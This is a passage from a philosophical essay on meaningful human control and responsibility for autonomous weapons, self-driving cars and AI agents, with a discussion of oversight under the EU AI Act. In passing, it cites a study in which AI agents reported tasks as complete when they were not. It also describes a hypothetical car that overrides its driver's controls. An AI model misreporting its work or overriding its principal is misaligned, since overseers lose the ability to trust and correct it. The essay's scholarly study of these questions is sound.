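Airliners carry collision avoidance systems, which coordinate with aircraft that come dangerously close and swerve to avoid them. In a split-second emergency the pilot defers to the system by default, but he may override it, for example when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding his. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who take this case from van den Hoven's earlier work, say that before the flight the pilot must check, or have others check, whether the system will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but didn't,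 and the system then prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to his failure to check.

This is a better answer to Agule than Fischer and Ravizza's rule. The pilot had good reason to give up control, so he is not at fault for that, but he may be at fault for giving it up to something he hadn't checked. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) describe the same kind of duty in general terms, following the political theorist Robert Goodin. To see to it that something happens, a person must satisfy himself that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and step in if it doesn't, though bad luck may still prevent the outcome.

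A pilot cannot inspect an airliner alone, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them has failed him, responsibility for the accident may trace back to that person. This extends the theory, since Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with the earlier and later acts of one individual. The older cases hint at this extension, because a driver is not responsible if someone else tampered with his brakes or drugged his tea. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty not to make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult. When a system has learned its behaviour from data, the designers bear most of the burden. A pilot would learn nothing from looking at the network's millions of numbers, so he can only check what the designers have tested and told him.

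### Ownership and the tracing condition compared

The tracing condition requires at least one human involved in the system's design or use to meet both requirements in the right-hand column.

| Ownership | Tracing condition |
|---|---|
| The agent sees that her choices affect the world. | The person understands, or is in the position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. |
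| She accepts that others may fairly react to her because of those effects. | The same person also understands, or is in the position to understand, that other people may fairly hold them to account for these effects, given their role. |
| She holds both views on appropriate evidence. | (none) |

The adaptation changes the mental requirement as well as the number of people. Fischer and Ravizza require an actual belief, whereas someone can be "in the position to understand" something without ever having thought about it. This is an improvement because it makes it harder to escape responsibility by not thinking about the matter. Fischer's willingness to drop the subjective element suggests that the change need not conflict with the original theory.

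Losing the evidence clause does little harm, because someone who understands a weapon has not just guessed right about it, and someone in a position to understand it must have evidence available. Requiring knowledge of the machine is a bigger change. Fischer keeps the conditions on knowledge separate from those on control, but here knowing what a device can do becomes part of controlling it. That seems right for a weapon, since a commander who doesn't know what it will do can't use it to carry out her intentions.

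The tracing condition leaves out the control that both older ideas include. Max's responsibility goes back to something he did while he had control, but under the tracing condition responsibility goes back to what someone understands. A junior tester might know exactly how a weapon fails and expect people to blame her, while her superiors ignore her reports. She would seem to meet both requirements, although she could not have changed anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come close to fixing this when they explain that tracing requires individuals who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" against unwanted outcomes. They would do better to include this requirement in the condition itself.

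They also ask more of commanders than the condition does. They draw on Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, whose list of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon includes its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that battlespace, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. Requiring commanders to assess all this does not make them able to do so. Nor does a legal duty make them feel responsible, and people who rely on computers for decisions may feel less responsible. They therefore say the weapon may be out of control if commanders do not "perceive the ownership of these actions". This restores the requirement of actual belief, which the wording of the condition had made optional. But the belief is now about owning particular actions, rather than owning a mechanism as Fischer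 and Ravizza's agent does.

### Programmers who know and commanders who feel responsible

The difference between the two standards matters in a case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. The programmers of a weapon are well aware of its limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will take responsibility. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody intends any misuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that no one satisfies the tracing condition and that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

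The most useful part of the condition is that one person must have both kinds of understanding. If we could add up what different people understand, the programmers and commanders together would pass, and the commanders could still deploy the weapon in conditions it can't handle. But the intended verdict, that nobody passes, doesn't quite follow from the wording. The programmers already know the machine, and although they don't feel responsible, they could surely work out that people may blame them for keeping quiet about its limits. That puts them in a position to understand, so they pass. To rule them out, we need the stricter standard, on which someone must actually accept responsibility. That standard is better for deciding whether to deploy a weapon, since a programmer who could have spoken up but didn't protects nobody, but the weaker one is fairer for deciding afterwards whom to blame,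 because otherwise the programmers' indifference would excuse them.

The case also helps with the dispute over how close to an attack the human decision has to be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report Peter Asaro's view that a person must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Mark Roorda thinks such a decision is unnecessary if commanders follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's. Commanders who follow them will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and if a commander uses it elsewhere, responsibility traces to a conscious and culpable decision.

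Roorda's argument overlooks the commanders in the split case. They send the weapon where it can't cope, but they don't do so consciously or culpably, because they think it can. Asaro's rule doesn't solve this either. If the same badly trained people have to approve each attack a few seconds beforehand, they will approve the wrong ones with the same confidence. A late decision can at least take account of children who arrived after the planning, but only if the person deciding can see them and knows that the weapon can't.

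Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven side with Roorda in principle, since they think control does not require a person to be near the attack in space or time. They were closer to Asaro on the weapons of 2018. They held that a robot that could start an attack without human supervision, in surroundings as unpredictable as a modern battlefield, would not be under meaningful human control. These positions are consistent because how late a human must decide depends on how well someone could predict what the weapon will do, and in 2018 nobody could predict it well enough.

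### A gap in responsibility or in control

In a 2023 article, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps. When a machine causes harm, either nobody did anything wrong, so no blame is missing, or somebody did, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, and the blame belongs there. They think the real danger is a *control gap*, in which a machine's control over its behaviour falls short of the guidance control it ought to imitate, exposing people to unacceptable risk. On this view, the split case needs no special theory of blame. Whoever sent the commanders out untrained may well be at fault, and the urgent task is to stop anyone using the weapon in situations where it fails.

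Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept much of this. They say that tracing is not just for finding someone to blame after an accident, and the people it requires are there to prevent accidents. Responsibility might still have to come first because, as van de Poel and Sand suggest, people sometimes take responsibility for something they don't yet control, and then try to gain control of it *because* they have taken responsibility. A commander who regards the weapon's errors as her own has a reason to demand the test results and to refuse a mission for which there are none.

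The two views differ on a weapon that is as safe as anyone could ask, but that nobody both understands and accepts responsibility for. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would find no control gap here, but the weapon fails the tracing condition. If the software or the battlefield is likely to change, the tracing condition is the better test, because there is nobody to notice when the weapon stops being safe. If nothing ever changed, it is hard to say what a person who did both would add, except that the families of the dead would have someone to turn to.

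## An unlawful order, a self-driving car and an AI secretary: whose reasons the machine must follow

In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the same person has the reasons and acts on them. A machine's designers, owners, operators and bystanders may have conflicting reasons, so someone has to say whose reasons the machine must follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this to be decided case by case, based on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances.

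Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war. They hold that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it follows the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. They accept that meaningful human control does not by itself protect against evil controllers. Their verdict seems fair, since the commander should not escape blame by claiming that the weapon was out of control. But it fits badly with the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to *moral* reasons. If she wants to flatten a village regardless of the law, her wish explains her action but does not count in favour of it.

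### What moves the commander and what ought to move her

Veluwenkamp (2022) separates two meanings of "reason". A motivating reason is what a person acts on, and on an influential account it is a mental state. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act. If it will stay dry, Alida has no normative reason to take the umbrella. Several writers who developed the tracking condition after 2018 wrote about people's intentions and plans, so they were dealing with motivating reasons.

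Veluwenkamp argues that the condition must concern normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory, on which it is based, does. An addict with an irresistible craving has motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes the drug will provide it. But Fischer and Ravizza excuse her because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would be in control, and so would someone acting under hypnosis.

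On this reading the commander's weapon fails the tracking condition, since it cannot respond to the fact that the villagers are civilians. She is still responsible, and her case resembles that of Max, the drunk driver. She could have responded to the law before the launch, and she knew what the weapon would do, so her responsibility traces back to the launch. The failure of tracking is a good reason for everyone else to keep the weapon from her. This reading is better than the 2018 verdict, which lets a weapon fit only for war crimes pass the tracking test.

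The normative reading can look too strict for ordinary machines. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Designers could make the car disregard all reasons for and against a passenger's destination. A defender of Veluwenkamp could also say that the passenger's right to choose where he goes is itself a normative reason to obey him, even when he chooses badly, whereas the commander has no such right to choose a target.

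### Reasons that everyone shares

Some reasons are agent-relative, such as a son's reason to visit a woman because she is *his* mother. If the visit matters only for the happiness it produces, the reason is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce as much by going has the same reason to go. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral, and many other philosophers think a good number are.

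Veluwenkamp sees a problem with using tracking to show who is responsible, on the idea that the people whose reasons a system tracks are the people in control of it. The danger to children at a target is a reason not to fire for the commander, the programmer and any passer-by, so the fact that a weapon tracks it does not show which of them is in control. One solution is to deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but that means rejecting many moral theories. Another is to go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking only to specify how the machine should behave, and to use the tracing condition to determine who is responsible.

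Kevin Baum and colleagues reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. A professor must keep an unpublished manuscript confidential as a member of her institution, and must make time for students as their supervisor. Even if confidentiality ultimately rests on reasons that everyone has, she has this duty because of her position, so a system that tracks it tracks *her* reasons. They accept that the theory then applies only to cases with a principal, a person who delegates to the system and whose roles supply the reasons.

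The reply settles the commander's case, since her role requires her to obey the laws of war whatever she wants. It is less successful at identifying one responsible person. The commander and her legal adviser both have a duty to protect civilians, so a weapon that ignores civilians fails to track the reasons of both. Moreover, we identify them by their roles, which we could learn from an organisation chart without looking at the weapon's behaviour. That comes close to Veluwenkamp's own proposal to keep responsibility out of the tracking condition.

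### A car that stops when its owner wants to drive on

Even one person's reasons can conflict, because some are much closer to the act than others. A driver turns right to leave the motorway, and she is leaving it to get home early so that she will be rested for work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place such reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer right, are simple and close in time to the car's movement. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely, are more complex and further from the movement in time, and laws and social norms are more distal still. The scale only ranks reasons by their relative closeness, so it still applies to a Mars rover that obeys a steering command 14 minutes late. The distinction between proximal and distal reasons is independent of the one between motivating and normative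 reasons, since a driver can be mistaken about a single turn or about her whole career.

They give two rules as an example of how a designer could use the scale:

- Set aside any reason that clashes with a more distal one.
- Among the reasons that are left, respond to the most proximal.

John is driving home late at night with the autopilot on. His car steers round a wreck and starts to pull over. John knows he ought to help but doesn't want to, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The first rule excludes his intention to accelerate because it conflicts with a more distal reason, the legal duty to rescue. The same duty excludes his plan to go home. The steering wheel and pedals stop working, and the car parks with its hazard lights on. It places an emergency call, and a voice tells John to put on his safety vest and help.

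Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use such cars to show that more automation can mean more human control, provided the car responds better to the relevant human reasons, which may be a lawmaker's. They do not advocate these cars, and they say that other rules could give more weight to the driver's freedom. They find the opposite fault in the Tesla that crashed in 2016 and killed its driver. It would have braked if he had braked, so it responded to his proximal reasons. But its sensors missed a lorry crossing the road, and it could not check whether he was ready to step in and slow to a stop if he wasn't. It therefore failed to respond to his plan to arrive safely.

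The two rules need correcting, even as a sketch. Suppose braking for a child would make a passenger late for work. The passenger's plan to arrive on time is more distal than the intention to brake, so the first rule, read literally, forbids braking. The norm against killing is more distal than either and ought to cancel the plan, but the rules don't specify that a cancelled reason can no longer exclude others.

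### Feeling in control

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, May 2026) examined when drivers feel that they have meaningful control. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, recruited around Delft's technical university, drove in a simulator. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the drivers could only steer as they overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In one mode, driver and automation turned the wheel together the whole time. In the other, a driver who pushed the wheel hard enough took over completely, and the automation resumed once the driver had eased off for more than a second. Everyone drove once by hand and four times in each mode. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver had not stepped in.

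Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner when they shared the wheel throughout, and they kept further from a collision. The researchers detected the driver's response differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time.

After each drive, people rated statements from 1 to 10, such as whether they had sufficient control and whether the car understood their intentions. The researchers had predicted fifteen links between these ratings and how people drove, and they confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood by the car. One other link was statistically significant but was the opposite of what they had predicted, because slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. Even if none of the fifteen links were real, there would be roughly a one in five chance of finding at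 least one that strong, so this result may mean little.

A driver's feeling of being understood is not evidence that the car tracks the driver's reasons. The automation followed a pre-recorded path with fixed settings, and George and colleagues point out that it never understood anyone. People felt understood when the wheel resisted them less. Tracking depends on what the car would have done if the driver's reasons had been different, which cannot be learned from a rating of how understood the driver felt. The researchers also say that perceived control does not show that a system meets the conditions for meaningful human control, and that their sample is too small and uniform to generalise from.

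The ratings are more relevant to ownership. Drivers felt responsible in both modes, and the researchers think telling them beforehand that they were responsible was enough to produce this feeling. Fischer and Ravizza require a person's belief that he is responsible to rest on appropriate evidence. This requirement is useful here because a manufacturer's instructions could make a driver feel responsible for a crash he had no time to prevent.

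### Overriding without guiding

The supervising driver is nearly the opposite of the driver of Fischer's second car, though none of these writers compares them. Fischer's driver guides his broken car round the corner for his own reasons but could not make it go anywhere else. The supervising driver, whose hands rest on the wheel while the automation steers, can make the car go elsewhere but is not guiding it. He does guide his own inaction if he watches the road and decides to leave the wheel alone, but not if his attention has wandered. In that case, his power to override is of little use unless he notices the motorcyclist in time.

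John can do neither once his car has taken over. But if he had decided to stop at the wreck himself, he would have been like the man in the broken car. John would have guided the car to the roadside and deserved credit for it, although the car would have stopped anyway.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, mainly in the form of a power to override them. In the passages that Baum and colleagues quote, the overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. She must also be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output. In Fischer's terms, this is regulative control together with the knowledge needed to exercise it. These passages do not require the system's behaviour to come from her reasons when she does not intervene.

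An advantage of this approach is that an inspector can easily test a stop button. But Black could also override Jones, through the chip in Jones's brain. As long as the chip did nothing, the vote was Jones's own and he was responsible for it. If a machine takes Jones's place, there may be nobody who is responsible as Jones was, and it is not obvious that an overseer with Black's powers becomes responsible for everything she does not stop.

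### A week of reasonable refusals

Baum and colleagues describe a professor who leads a research group and lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, answering routine messages, arranging meetings and declining the less important ones. Each refusal is defensible, for example because the slot is taken or the topic is peripheral. But students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have taken the slots, so over a week students get a disproportionate share of the refusals. The professor cares about supervising them and would never have agreed to this.

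The power to override hardly helps her. If she checked every refusal, she would be doing the secretary's work herself, and she would probably approve each one. The secretary responds well to the proximal reasons for each refusal but fails to track a distal reason, her commitment to her students.

As a remedy, Baum and colleagues propose that the professor write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. It states what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She might write that supervision takes priority over interviews, and that she wants to decide for herself before the agent turns the same student away twice. The agent has to track this agenda, and its developers have to ensure that it does through training and outside limits on what it can do. The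 professor then reads the record of its actions and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues want the agenda to contain reasons as well as rules, because new facts can always create exceptions. For example, she normally ignores unsolicited requests from the press, but not one from an old collaborator who is writing as a journalist.

An agenda can restore tracking only for reasons the professor has thought to include. Baum and colleagues expect her to discover unwritten commitments by inspecting the record, but by then the students have lost a week. Baum and colleagues also suggest trial runs on simulated correspondence, which would catch some of these omissions earlier. They doubt that current agents meet their requirements, citing a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when they were not. They conclude that developers and users should put off high-risk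 deployments if such oversight is necessary and nobody can yet provide it.

### An answer in place of blame

Suppose the professor did everything right and the agent still harmed a student in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues say she then has "strict moral answerability", an idea that one of them, Maximilian Kiener, developed earlier. The student may demand an explanation, and the professor owes one. She can justify what happened, or concede that it was wrong and offer an excuse. If she can do neither, she is open to blame. Her answerability is strict, as some criminal offences are, because it does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

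David Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity in the situation to respond to the reasons against what she did. Kiener replies that the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type, and that taking precautions is a way of responding to those reasons.

In Fischer and Ravizza, ownership depends on how the agent sees herself. The professor is answerable because of her role, whatever she believes about herself, and her first duty is to give reasons. This avoids much of Vargas's difficulty about foresight, since she need not have foreseen the particular harm. But it closes the responsibility gap partly by requiring less of her. An explanation may satisfy a student who missed a meeting, but the parents of a child killed by a weapon may reasonably want someone to blame. Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question.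 They add that the company that supplied the agent may also be fully answerable, without reducing what the professor owes.

### When the reasons leave the choice open

Kozlovski argues that even when we know whose reasons count, those reasons often don't determine what the machine should do. All these proposals assume that they will. In Joseph Raz's example, a person is choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they aren't equally good in the way that would make it sensible to toss a coin. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*.

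A system could track every relevant reason and still have no basis for choosing between the remaining options. Kozlovski imagines an officer whose soldiers mutiny over grievances such as unpaid wages. The officer can negotiate or punish, and has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Programmers could give each consideration a number and calculate the best response, but they would have to invent the unit of measurement. Kozlovski makes the same complaint about the scale from proximal to distal reasons. This is a little unfair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that the scale gives only relative positions. Still, a reason's distance from an act does not measure its importance, so a designer who uses the scale to settle conflicts is making a choice that the reasons do not determine.

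Tracing also becomes harder. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A, when the reasons would equally have allowed giving it to patient B. The doctor can show that A was a reasonable choice. But if B's family asks why A came first, she cannot just cite A's age or number of children, since other factors favoured B. Kozlovski thinks blame is the least affected, because assessing it may only require establishing that the decision did not rest on bad reasons. Explaining the decision is harder, and strict moral answerability demands an explanation. Designers could have the system make no recommendation in such cases, but the system would not be much use if they are common.

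People often make choices of this kind. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Kozlovski discusses, thinks that someone in this position can give herself a new reason to choose one option by committing herself to it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory can also accommodate the new clarinettist, because her choice came from her own mechanism, which would have responded to a decisive reason if there had been one. When a machine chooses between A and B, perhaps no person has made such a commitment.

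Kozlovski leaves the question of how commitments could enter these systems to later work. The professor's agenda suggests one way. She can decide in advance that students come first, even where the reasons would also permit the opposite. A hospital could likewise decide that when the reasons favour neither patient, the one who has waited longer gets the organ. The doctor could then truthfully tell B's family that the reasons allowed either choice, and who had made the choice.
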